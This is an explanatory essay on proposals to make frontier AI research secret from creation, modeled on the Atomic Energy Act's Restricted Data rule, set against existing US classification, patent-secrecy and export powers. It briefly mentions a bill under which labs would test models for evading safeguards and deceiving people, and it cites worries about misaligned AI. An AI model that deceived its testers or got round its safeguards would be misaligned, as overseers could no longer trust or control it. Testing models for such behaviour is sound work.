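# Should frontier AI techniques be secret from creation? Proposals for an AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act

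## What does it mean for information to be born secret?

Information is "born secret", or "born classified", if it is secret from its creation, whoever the creator is. Suppose a physics student with no tie to the government works out an original design for an atomic bomb. On the usual reading of American law, that design is secret as soon as it is on paper, even if no official knows it exists. By contrast, a Pentagon official's memo on troop movements becomes secret only when someone with the authority to classify it decides that it should be secret and marks it.

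The "born secret" rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. It applies only to nuclear information, but some writers have suggested a similar law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Judging that suggestion requires understanding the nuclear rule, which in practice is less automatic than its nickname implies.

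### Ordinary classification

Most American secrets are classified under a presidential order rather than a statute of this kind. The Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), call these secrets National Security Information. Information falls into this category when an official has determined, under Executive Order 13526 or another such order, that it needs protection and has marked the document accordingly. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not cover the student's notebook.

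Ordinary secrecy can also end automatically, on a certain date or after a certain event, but the department forbids the automatic declassification of documents that contain nuclear information.

### "All data"

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defines a separate category for nuclear secrets, Restricted Data, as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition therefore covers data about power stations as well as warheads. It excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

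The born-secret reading follows from the structure of this definition, which covers all information on three subjects except what officials have removed. If a discovery made this morning concerns one of those subjects, it is already covered, because no official can have removed it yet. It doesn't matter who made the discovery, or whether that person worked from secret documents or library books. The discovery also doesn't have to involve hardware. Under the Act, a weapon's "design" includes the research and development data behind the blueprints, and "research and development" includes theoretical analysis, so a page of equations can qualify.

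"Born secret" is a disputed interpretation of these words. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), the people who created the category do not seem to have foreseen this interpretation; officials came to take "all data" literally over the following years. Howard Morland, who wrote the magazine article behind the 1979 *Progressive* case, the doctrine's one inconclusive test in court, objected on principle and later compared the rule to a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas. An Energy Department writer acknowledged in 2006 that the doctrine had caused a "great deal of controversy".

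The literal reading still has good support in the text. The criminal section on communicating Restricted Data applies to "whoever" has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 bill, explained at the time that officials could use their power of withdrawal only to reduce the scope of the crime. He wanted to calm a fear that the government would keep adding subjects to the secret list. But his assurance holds only if the definition itself, rather than an official, determines what starts out secret. Wellerstein's doubt about whether McMahon also had in mind private citizens working out information on their own seems fair.

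### From 1946 to 1954

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members. It kept the project's tight restrictions on information. The drafters added the Restricted Data category rather late, after news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of Soviet spying. They feared for "the secret" of the bomb and doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was enough to protect it. The 1946 Act also opens by declaring that atomic energy should, so far as practicable, strengthen "free competition in private enterprise", an aim that was hard to reconcile with the secrecy. The Commission declassified little in its first years, and researchers often could not tell what they were free to publish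 or discuss.

In the 1954 Act, Congress added the word "design" to the definition and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", which could also include hydrogen bomb fuels. The Act also opened the field to industry. It listed "widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy among its purposes, and a new chapter provided for commercial licenses. Companies could not build reactors from data they were not allowed to read, so some data had to be declassified. The Act set the test for this, which was whether the data could be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Commission gave firms permits to access the rest.

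### How data leaves the category

Information can leave the category through declassification under section 142 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 2162). The Energy Department, which now fills the Commission's role, must determine "from time to time" which data can be published without undue risk, and must then declassify them. It must also keep the whole category under continuous review. Officials can release data that carry some risk, provided they judge that risk acceptable for the country. In the preceding section, Congress told them to favor openness where they could, stating that the spread of scientific and technical information on atomic energy "should be permitted and encouraged" for the sake of free criticism and industrial progress.

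The Energy and Defense Departments jointly decide whether to release data that relate mainly to the military use of weapons, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, material in this category, such as weapon yields and storage locations, is still classified, but officials protect it much as they protect ordinary secrets. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly make a similar transfer for information on other countries' nuclear programs. Officials can also return weapon-design information from the Formerly Restricted category to Restricted Data.

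Under the Department of Energy's rules, Restricted Data stay classified even if they appear in public without permission, although officials will consider declassifying them if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. While the data remain classified, people with access must not confirm or expand on what they read in the open literature.

### What officials do with new information

Practice differs most from the nickname "born secret" in how officials handle new information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they presume that new information within the definition is classified until the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". To make that determination, the Director must find both that the information concerns one of the three subjects and that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk.

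The rules require the Director to consider dangers, such as whether the information would help a hostile state or terrorist group make a weapon. The Director also considers reasons for openness, including the information's value to public debate, its contribution to economic growth, and whether knowledgeable people already know it, in which case classifying it would damage the system's credibility. If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot classify the information. Officials may not use the category to hide errors, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They presume that information about basic science and civilian power reactors (except uranium enrichment) is unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified.

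The statute uses undue risk only as the test for declassifying data, but the department's regulation also makes it a condition for classifying new data. The department has in effect added a harm test to the statute's definition, which contains none, so a law that copied the statute's wording for another technology would not include that test.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information a private person produced outside any government contract is Restricted Data. The official must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, though the notice need not reveal any details.

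How this fits with secrecy at birth is not entirely clear. Perhaps the Secretary only confirms that the information was secret from the start, since the presumption applies to all new information within the definition. The department's definition of an initial determination supports this reading. But its statement that it "may classify" privately generated information suggests that the Secretary makes the information secret, in which case the student's design was not born secret. A cautious student would have to assume that the design was secret from the start.

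In at least one area, the department has openly let research develop before classifying it. Under procedures in force by 2002, scientists could do unclassified work on new methods of separating isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method showed a reasonable potential for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material.

These softer steps are in a regulation, Part 1045, which the Department of Energy can change more easily than Congress can change a statute. In May 2026 the department issued a rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have let Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, but the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) that a companion proposal with the same goal left the department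 free to act later. If Part 1045 lapsed, the statute's "all data" would still be the law, but the regulation's requirement of a written decision and its rule about doubt would no longer apply.

### Crimes and injunctions

The crimes of communicating and receiving Restricted Data don't cover writing the design down. Passing it on can be a crime, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Under section 2274 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation, including an ally, faces imprisonment for life or a term of years, a fine of up to $100,000, or both a term and a fine. (The 1946 Act had allowed the death penalty, which Congress removed in 1969.) A person who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" the data will be used in one of those ways faces up to ten years,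 a fine of up to $50,000, or both. Attempts and conspiracies are also covered. Acquiring Restricted Data carries the same maximum of life, but it is a crime only if the person has the intent; "reason to believe" is not enough.

Insiders face a stricter rule but a much lighter penalty. The section of the U.S. Code on *Disclosure of Restricted Data* applies to present and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees of the Commission, and employees of those contractors and licensees. They commit an offense if they knowingly give Restricted Data to someone unauthorized to receive it, and know or have reason to believe that the data are Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized. The prosecutor does not have to prove that they intended or expected to harm the country. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

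A student who shows the design to a roommate probably commits none of these crimes, because she is not an insider, intends no harm, and may have no reason to expect any. A magazine editor who prints the design is at greater legal risk, because it will reach foreign governments, and the editor almost certainly knows this.

Prosecution comes after the secret is out, but section 2280 of the U.S. Code lets the government act earlier. When the Commission judges that a person "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order to stop it. The court may grant the order once the Commission has shown that this is so. The government relied on this power in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing Morland's article. This power does more than any other part of the scheme to keep a private person's idea secret, and it also conflicts most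 directly with the freedom of the press.

### What would be the secret in AI?

Congress went to these lengths because the data concerned nuclear weapons. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet for people who handle such documents, explains that these weapons have seemed so unlike others, and so destructive, that slowing their spread took extraordinary measures. Whoever drafts an AI version has to decide which data would take the place of bomb designs and plutonium production, and there are two main candidates.

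Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a very large file that a person with enough computing power can copy and run. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and research findings that make AI training or operation better or cheaper. Suppose researchers find that feeding a model its training texts in a particular order achieves the same performance with a third less computing. The rule for ordering the texts is an algorithmic secret. It might fit on one page, and a departing employee could memorize it and take it to a rival. The rival could then use it to train a different model. Someone who stole only the weights would have one finished model, but not necessarily the method used to train it.

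In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. Alex Mark is at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both work on the risks of advanced AI. The paper likens computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. By that analogy, a born-secret rule would most naturally cover methods. Model weights are harder to place because they are data, like a blueprint, but also the finished device. The 1954 Act covers nuclear material and nuclear information in separate chapters, and weights have features of both material and information.

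## Who has proposed this for AI, and what exactly do they ask for?

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill that would make AI research secret from creation. The closest proposals are an outline by Mark and Scher and a draft treaty on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every mental task). According to a much-repeated story, Biden administration officials threatened something similar in 2024. Better-known calls for an AI "Manhattan Project" also involve secrecy, but mostly secrecy that would bind only the people who join the project.

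Some proponents want to keep American methods away from China, some want to keep dangerous methods away from terrorists and criminals, and some want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. These aims call for different laws. A government that wants to stay ahead of China would let its own laboratories keep making discoveries in secret, while one that fears superintelligence would rather nobody made them.

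### Mark and Scher's classification scheme

Mark and Scher wrote for lawmakers who want AI restrictions that courts will uphold. They examine two policies that they think belong together. One is a licensing system that would require a developer to get the government's approval to train a powerful model, release its weights or offer access to it online. The other is classifying AI research. Companies would release models once they were safe, and researchers would release their findings once the government had declassified them.

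Read literally, the rule for researchers is very close to the nuclear one, because findings that have to wait for declassification must start out secret, and the scheme would also cover research done outside the government. But Mark and Scher describe the mechanism differently elsewhere in the paper. There, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify different forms of research, and anyone who published that research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. This sounds more like ordinary classification extended to private work.

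The difference would matter a great deal to a graduate student who discovers a better order for a model's training texts. She would need permission to post the result if findings are secret until declassified, but could post it right away if an agency has to classify the subject first and none has done so. Mark and Scher discuss whether frontier AI research could be "born secret" and present the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent, so they have at least considered the stricter reading. But their scheme is an outline, and whoever drafts the law would have to choose between the two readings.

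It is also a little unclear how strongly they favor the idea. In their introduction, they say that they do not specifically endorse giving these policies priority and offer them as examples of legally robust methods, but in their executive summary they call both policies "sound". They probably like the idea and are mainly interested in whether it would be legal. They are cautious about its legality because they expect courts to treat research classification as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication), which is presumptively unconstitutional.

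All three motives appear in the paper. Mark and Scher worry mainly about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They also want to keep research methods from malicious actors, and they note that governments may not want to give valuable intellectual property to rivals. They think research needs its own controls because discoveries make the next model more capable, and licensing finished models does not stop a discovery from spreading.

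Mark and Scher cite the nuclear record as evidence that secrecy can work. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group or other private body possessing one. They say the secrecy rules' contribution to this record "may be indirect", which seems right, because plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to get and that alone could explain much of the record. They acknowledge that the barriers to AI development are considerably lower.

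Mark and Scher find that no agency currently has the authority to classify private AI research, so they want Congress to grant it explicitly by statute. They also want Congress to exempt the new agency from most of the usual steps in making regulations, because they think frontier models would change faster than the rules. Under the normal procedure, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take up to 90 more days to review the final version. These steps can take eight months in total, not counting the time needed to write the rule, and a complex rule may need a 180-day comment period. Getting permission to collect information from AI companies on a standard form can take more than 200 days, and Mark and Scher want the agency exempted from that too.

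The exemptions have a bigger drawback in a secrecy law than in most other laws. Under a born-secret rule, the definition of secret information determines who may publish and, in some cases, who has committed a crime. An agency with these exemptions could change that definition without first hearing from the researchers affected. Mark and Scher accept this drawback because they consider hurried AI development far more dangerous than hurried regulation. They also suggest that declassification could follow the procedures of the 1954 Act, which would at least give AI research a way out of the secret category.

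### A treaty that would ban the research itself

Aaron Scher also co-wrote the other detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out the full text of a treaty, with a commentary on each article. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the two closest written proposals come from a small circle of people with much the same fears.

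The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limits the size of AI training runs, keeps track of AI chips, and restricts research. Article VIII deals with research. It restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine the checks on whether countries are complying. The article gives four examples:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs;
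- methods for training across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

An international office called the Research Controls division would decide what falls on which side of the line. Each member country would send a representative to it. The division would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor and open to the division's review, and "prohibited" work, which governments must prevent anyone on their territory from doing. Members could not fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research either. The division could revise the categories as the technology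 changed, or when researchers asked it to. (The draft text uses the word "classifies" for this sorting. It does not mean "makes secret".)

The treaty is much harsher than the Atomic Energy Act in what it forbids. Article VIII would require the student's country to stop her from doing the equivalent AI research at all, while the Act does not punish her for writing down her bomb design. The treaty is also more open than the Act, because her government would have to make controlled research available to an office in which China has a seat. An American official whose aim was to beat China would not want such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

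The draft comes closest to a born-secret rule in how it treats accidental discoveries. Article IX requires each country to have an agency that can receive reports of "inadvertent discoveries" and contain those discoveries. If a researcher accidentally found a much cheaper way to train models, that knowledge would apparently be restricted from that moment, simply because it fit the definition.

The commentary on Article VIII cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting dangerous information in advance, and quotes its definition of Restricted Data. A footnote mentions that the 1954 Act opened some of the data to private companies. Scher and colleagues describe the 1946 Act as still in force, but Congress replaced the definition they quote in 1954. The older definition released only data that could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security",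 a stricter test than the current "undue risk" standard.

The lesson they draw is sensible despite the slip. Private people can create Restricted Data, even by accident, so a born-secret law needs somebody to make everyday decisions about what it covers, however good its definition is. They want the Research Controls division to make those decisions for AI.

They also cite the 1946 Act's fines and prison terms for unauthorized disclosure as a precedent for punishment. The treaty would let each country set its own penalties, provided they were severe enough to deter violations. In a footnote, the authors suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

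Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they propose it mainly because better algorithms would undermine the treaty's limits on the size of training runs. Such improvements cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. If a dangerous model needs 10^24 operations today, at that rate it would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. To keep up, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers. They doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

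Progress can also jump without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A quite different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than current methods.

This is a good argument mainly for people who already accept a cap on training. Without a cap, there is no threshold for better algorithms to undermine, and a government that just wants its own companies to win would welcome the threefold gain each year, as long as it stayed within the country. The argument also depends on the trend continuing, and it is hard to know whether it will.

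Enforcement would rely mainly on monitoring people. Inspectors could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track their employment, and American and Chinese auditors could be stationed inside high-risk organizations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, which they think is few enough to monitor. For domestic law, they suggest starting more gently, by limiting the publication and funding of research. Limits on publication would resemble the Atomic Energy Act much more closely than the full treaty does.

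These proposals are not close to being adopted. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Even if the United States signed the treaty, it would still need domestic legislation, since Article IX requires each country to pass or amend whatever laws it needs to punish violators.

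### Andreessen's story about the White House

Both proposals come from outside government. The main source for the claim that officials have considered the nuclear approach is Marc Andreessen, a founder of the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He met Biden administration officials to discuss AI in May 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). By July he was describing the conversation on a podcast he and his partner Ben Horowitz made to explain why they were backing Donald Trump.

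Fortune (2024) reported Andreessen's account of the exchange. The two investors had objected that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, might force the government to ban some kinds of higher mathematics. In a reply that Andreessen called "verbatim", the officials told him that the government had "classified whole entire areas of physics" in the nuclear era, that the research had "vanished", and that they could do it again and would classify any area of math they thought was "leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate the idea that linear algebra, which undergraduates learn from textbooks, might become a state secret.

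He told the story again in December to the journalist Bari Weiss. In that version, the officials said they would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if they decided they needed to. The two accounts agree in substance but differ in wording, which is a reason not to take "verbatim" too literally. He also linked the threat to a wider plan. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of a conservative media watchdog, quoted him as saying that officials expected AI to be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government".

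Andreessen's account is more credible because he gave it in public within about two months of the meetings and has kept to its main points since. But he had a good deal at stake, as his firm makes money from the kind of small company that such a plan would have shut out. The Free Press page for his December interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, reports that he donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political groups and discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press.

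Little evidence corroborates Andreessen's account. Horowitz might count as a second witness, since Fortune describes the exchange as between both partners and the White House, but he is Andreessen's business partner and the quoted words are Andreessen's. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, called the account "True", MRC Free Speech America reported in March 2026. Sacks held no post in the Biden administration, so his word adds little about what its officials said in private. Andreessen also told the podcaster Joe Rogan about the spring meetings. Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* treats that interview as a revelation, but it adds no new witness.

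TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's AI meetings. Altman was not neutral either, because OpenAI would very likely have been one of the two or three big companies. His disagreement does not settle what an official said to Andreessen, and no official who was there appears to have confirmed the remark.

The remark, if someone did make it, also overstates the reach of the Atomic Energy Act. A lot of nuclear research did become secret after the war, but not "whole entire areas of physics". And if Mark and Scher are right that no agency can classify private AI research today, the officials would have needed a new law to carry out their threat. The story is some evidence that people in Washington were drawing the nuclear analogy in 2024, but it is weak evidence of a plan, and it includes no text, mechanism or agency to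 assess.

### Secrecy for those who join

Three other documents often come up in the same discussions because they compare AI with the atomic bomb or propose a national project to build AI. None requires a born-secret law.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter "The Project", he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will take charge of the effort to build superintelligence, and the leading researchers will move to a secure site. He is more worried about algorithmic secrets than almost anyone else in this debate, and argues that the laboratories are in effect giving theirs away to China. His remedy is to guard the people and buildings that hold the secrets. The plan does not require silencing an academic outside the project who independently finds one of the same methods.

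In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. The commission wanted the United States to compete with China. It called for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top priority rating for AI supplies in defense procurement. Such a program would no doubt produce classified work, but the commission did not ask for a new category of secrets.

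The consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. Its main concern is that Chinese spies could steal from or sabotage a government-backed project, and its remedies mostly concern the security of laboratories, data centers and supply chains. Its position is close to Aschenbrenner's, with more emphasis on physical facilities.

The Army kept the original Manhattan Project secret for years without an Atomic Energy Act, because the people with the secrets mostly worked for the project or its contractors. The born-secret rule adds something only when someone outside the project has the idea, so asking for an AI Manhattan Project is not the same as asking for an AI version of the Act. An AI project could well lead to such a law, as the original did in 1946, but that is a prediction about Congress, and these authors did not propose it.

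### "Digital nuclear weapons"

In the summer of 2026, a serving intelligence chief took up the comparison with the bomb, and at least one account of what he said suggested a new plan to control AI developers. That account, *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (Antipov, 2026), appeared on a Russian security news site on July 2. Its subheading says that the American authorities have thought up a radical way to bring civilian developers under their control.

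The article describes no new plan of this kind. It draws on a story by the news agency AFP, which appeared in English as The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had spoken on June 30 at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. The text the CIA later published, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), contains one sentence on the subject. He said that he and the President's advisers had discussed frontier models, and that it "would not be misplaced" to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

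Most of the speech is about how the CIA buys and uses technology. Ratcliffe complained that the agency used to need up to 24 months to acquire a new tool and at least nine more to check its security. He wanted most purchases done within six months. He accused foreign adversaries of working to steal American advances, but he neither proposed classifying AI research nor mentioned the Atomic Energy Act.

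The "radical way" seems to be Antipov's label, or his editor's, for measures the government had already taken. On June 12 it imposed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The Straits Times called this the first time a government had forced the withdrawal of a frontier model. On June 26 officials let a restricted group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 with very limited access and agreed to let the government vet its partners one by one. Critics called the orders a de facto licensing scheme.

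The government took these strong measures without any new statute on AI secrecy. The measures controlled who could use a finished model but did not make the methods behind it secret, so an outside researcher who worked out one of those methods in June 2026 would not have broken either arrangement by doing so.

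## Can the US government already make private AI research secret?

Several existing laws let the US government keep some private AI research secret or limit who receives it. None of them covers the ordinary case, in which a company or academic finds a better training method without government money and publishes it without applying for a patent. A born-secret law would mainly fill that gap.

### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

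The Atomic Energy Act already applies to AI in one respect, because a model can produce nuclear information. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and they see "a high chance" of liability. The fact that the model pieced the instructions together from public sources would not help the developer. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that a new combination of public facts can itself be secret, and it won a temporary ban on the article.

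That seems too confident. A prosecutor would have to show that the model's developers had at least the "reason to believe" that the Act requires of outsiders, and developers usually don't know what the model told a particular user.

Zhang and Henderson reply that developers have described the danger themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson also think the *Progressive* judge more or less assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. If another judge did the same, a company's own warnings would count against it.

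This argument supports an injunction better than it supports a prison sentence. The *Progressive* ruling was only a preliminary injunction, and it doesn't bind other courts. A warning that models may one day help with weapons also isn't sufficient reason to believe that a particular answer will be used against the United States. Another problem is that a company that studied the danger and published its findings would face more legal risk than one that never studied it.

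Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might itself be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear information from it. Perhaps only the weights that hold the information would be secret, though identifying them would be very hard in practice. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that contained the information would be secret. Once other people have the weights, filtering is extremely difficult, and the developer cannot take back the release.

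On this view, a developer could create Restricted Data without knowing it. If a model trained on ordinary physics texts became able to produce a warhead design, its weights would have been secret from the day they encoded the information. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. The biggest laboratories can ask officials privately, but smaller ones need a public procedure. Zhang and Henderson also say that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

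Zhang and Henderson compare these models to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information to show that an average physics student could do it. They write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If so, he would be a close real-life match for the student with the original bomb design. But their post gives no source for this claim, and it would need one before anyone relied on it as a precedent. Officials might have taken the paper away, or a professor might have declined to circulate it, and neither would be classification.

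The Act's secrecy rules apply only to nuclear information. The graduate student's rule for ordering a model's training texts has nothing to do with weapons, plutonium or reactors, so the Act does not cover it, even if somebody later uses the rule to train a model that can design a bomb. The Act might cover a training method developed specifically to simulate warheads, because that would concern weapon design, but very little frontier AI research is of that kind.

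### The ATOMIC Act

A bill now in Congress, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would help officials find out which models can produce nuclear secrets. Despite its name, it is not an Atomic Energy Act for AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on July 27. Three days later, ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that it was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee.

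The bill would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that manages the nuclear arsenal, set up a program to test advanced AI models. The National Laboratories would check whether the models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably, according to the press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to take part. The department would send Congress a report within a year, with advice on whether more legislation was needed, and then yearly updates until the program ended after seven years.

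Deseret News reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data". The definition also covers technical help likely to be useful to someone trying to get a nuclear weapon unlawfully. The sponsors thus seem to share Zhang and Henderson's view that a model can produce Restricted Data, but they would not expand that category. Because the bill protects companies' trade secrets, a training method that inspectors came across would remain the company's property rather than become a government secret. An aide to Maloy told the newspaper that the testing was "not putting guardrails" on AI, and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later.

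### Work done for the government

Ordinary classification under Executive Order 13526 can cover AI methods, but only those that the government owns or controls, or that are produced by or for it. A contract can therefore bring a private laboratory's work within the order.

When a company takes on classified work, the agency specifies which information is secret and how the company must protect it. If the company's researchers discover something else they think needs protection, under the order they must guard it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This is a little like secrecy from birth, because the researchers must protect the finding before any official has seen it, but an official still has to decide whether to classify it.

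The subject matter of AI research would rarely prevent officials from classifying it. The order lets them classify scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which could easily include a much cheaper way to train frontier models. But it forbids them to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

Whether the work was done for the government matters more. If a company adapts a model for the Pentagon under a classified contract and discovers a better training method along the way, the method probably counts as produced for the government. But the order does not cover the same method if another team at the company discovers it while working on a consumer chatbot with the company's own money. In practice, the same engineers may work on both products, and a cautious company might treat the method as classified everywhere.

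The government's reach therefore grows as laboratories accept defense work. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) noted reports that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and that other leading companies had accepted them for unclassified work. But a company can turn down such a contract, and many academics will never be offered one.

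### Patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest to a born-secret rule outside the nuclear field. It lets officials bar private inventors from disclosing their inventions, even if they have never worked for the government. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, notes that this power covers inventions the government neither owns nor controls.

The process starts when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens each application and shows the sensitive ones to defense agencies. According to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents "must issue a secrecy order" if the head of an interested agency concludes that publishing the invention would be detrimental to national security. While the order lasts, the office will not publish the application or grant the patent.

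The inventor may not describe the invention to anyone who did not already know of it. A willful breach can bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have trouble proving a loss, because they can't show the invention to possible buyers.

In peacetime a secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. Agencies renew most orders year after year, so the total stays high even when officials issue few new ones. The Federation of American Scientists reported 5,792 orders in force at the end of September 2018. Officials had imposed 85 that year and lifted 77. A speaker in the recorded discussion *Your patent sucks* gave a more recent figure of 6,543, which is plausible given the earlier numbers but did not come directly from the Patent Office.

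Few of these orders fall on inventors with no government connection. Officials call those that do "John Doe" orders, and issued 39 of them in the 2017 fiscal year, out of 132 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). *Your patent sucks* puts the number for 2025 at 18. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders were especially open to challenge as prior restraints, though it knew of no inventor who had brought such a case.

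If the graduate student applied for a patent on her ordering rule, the government could order her to keep it secret, much as it has done with private cryptographers. This slightly qualifies Mark and Scher's finding that no agency can classify private AI research. The agencies have not released their current criteria for these orders, so outsiders cannot tell how likely one is.

But she can avoid the risk by not applying for a patent. A company that wants to keep a method from its rivals has good reason to avoid patents, since a patent normally makes the invention public. A researcher who wants everyone to use a method can post it online. The Act has little effect on either of them and mainly affects people who want to both publish and own their inventions.

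### Exports

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, even inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the Commerce Department put a training method on its control list, an American laboratory might need a license before explaining the method to a Chinese engineer on its staff. The department can also act quickly against a single company, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. But its regulations generally do not apply to published information, or to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The department can therefore stop a company from sharing an unpublished method with selected foreigners, while a student who plans to publish hers remains free to share it with everyone. That makes sense for regulating trade, but it is nearly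 the opposite of a born-secret rule. Requiring a license to publish would close this gap but raise First Amendment problems. In the 1990s, a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who argued that export licensing of his encryption work was a prior restraint.

### The Defense Production Act

Officials looking for a broader power have turned to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for directing private industry for national defense. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked, used it to make companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The order relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government collect information, but requiring a company to report a method to officials does not stop it from sharing that method with others.

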